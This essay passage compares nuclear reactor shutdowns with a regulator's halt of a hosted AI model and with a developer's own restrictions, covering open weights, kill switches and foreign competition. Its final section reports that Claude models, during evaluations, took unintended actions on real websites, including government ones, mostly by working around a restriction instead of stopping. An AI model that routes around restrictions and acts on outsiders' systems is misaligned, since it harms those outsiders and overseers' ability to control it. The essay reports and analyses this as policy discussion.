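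The controls lasted 18 days, compared with 70 days for the quickest reactor restart approval. Anthropic had no physical repairs to make, and a developer can switch a hosted model back on within hours of getting permission. The speed is therefore weak evidence of how thoroughly the government examined the model. Without published criteria, other developers learned little about how to avoid a similar order.

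### Copies and competitors

Both halts worked because the owners still controlled the reactors and the model. Fable 5 ran on computers controlled by Anthropic or its partners, and users reached it over the internet. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. A regulator can forbid further distribution, but it cannot retrieve the copies or add safeguards to them. The duty to maintain a kill switch would not help either, because a user could remove the switch.

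For such models, the decision has to come before release, when a test result can still change the outcome. This strengthens the case for the approval schemes that Anderljung and colleagues, among others, have proposed. Mistakes are also harder to correct. If a better test revealed the same danger a month after release, the only remaining options would be measures outside the model, such as repairing the software it could attack.

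Foreign competition also weakens a halt. When the NRC closed Surry 1, Virginia's customers got more expensive electricity from other plants, and no foreign company could offer them power from a reactor with the same fault. Customers who lose an AI model may switch within minutes to one from another country. If that model is equally dangerous, the halt takes business from the first developer without making anyone safer. The European Commission can partly avoid this problem in Europe, because it regulates foreign developers that sell there, but it cannot control what they offer elsewhere.

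A halt is also less disruptive when users can easily switch to something else. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout June, and most customers could presumably continue their work with one of those. A regulator may therefore be able to stop an AI model on weaker evidence than it would need for a power station, as long as it treats similar models alike and people do not depend on that particular model for essential services.

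### Developers' own restrictions

An AI developer can act before any regulator has grounds to, much as Duquesne Light stopped producing power at Beaver Valley on 9 March 1979, four days before the NRC's order. In October 2026 Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, a step it announced in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During tests and internal work, its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic suspended access even though it described the impact as minimal.

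This step was narrower than Duquesne Light's, since customers could keep using the models. It also came after the models had acted on other people's websites, while the utility shut down its reactor because of a calculation. Anthropic can decide for itself when to restore the access, whereas Duquesne Light's pause became an order within days, after which the company needed the NRC's permission to restart.

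The restriction protects outsiders from the tests, but it may also make the tests less informative. A model that behaves well on a simulated website may not behave well on a real one. Beaver Valley's owner didn't face this trade-off, because engineers could examine the pipes at least as well with the reactor off.
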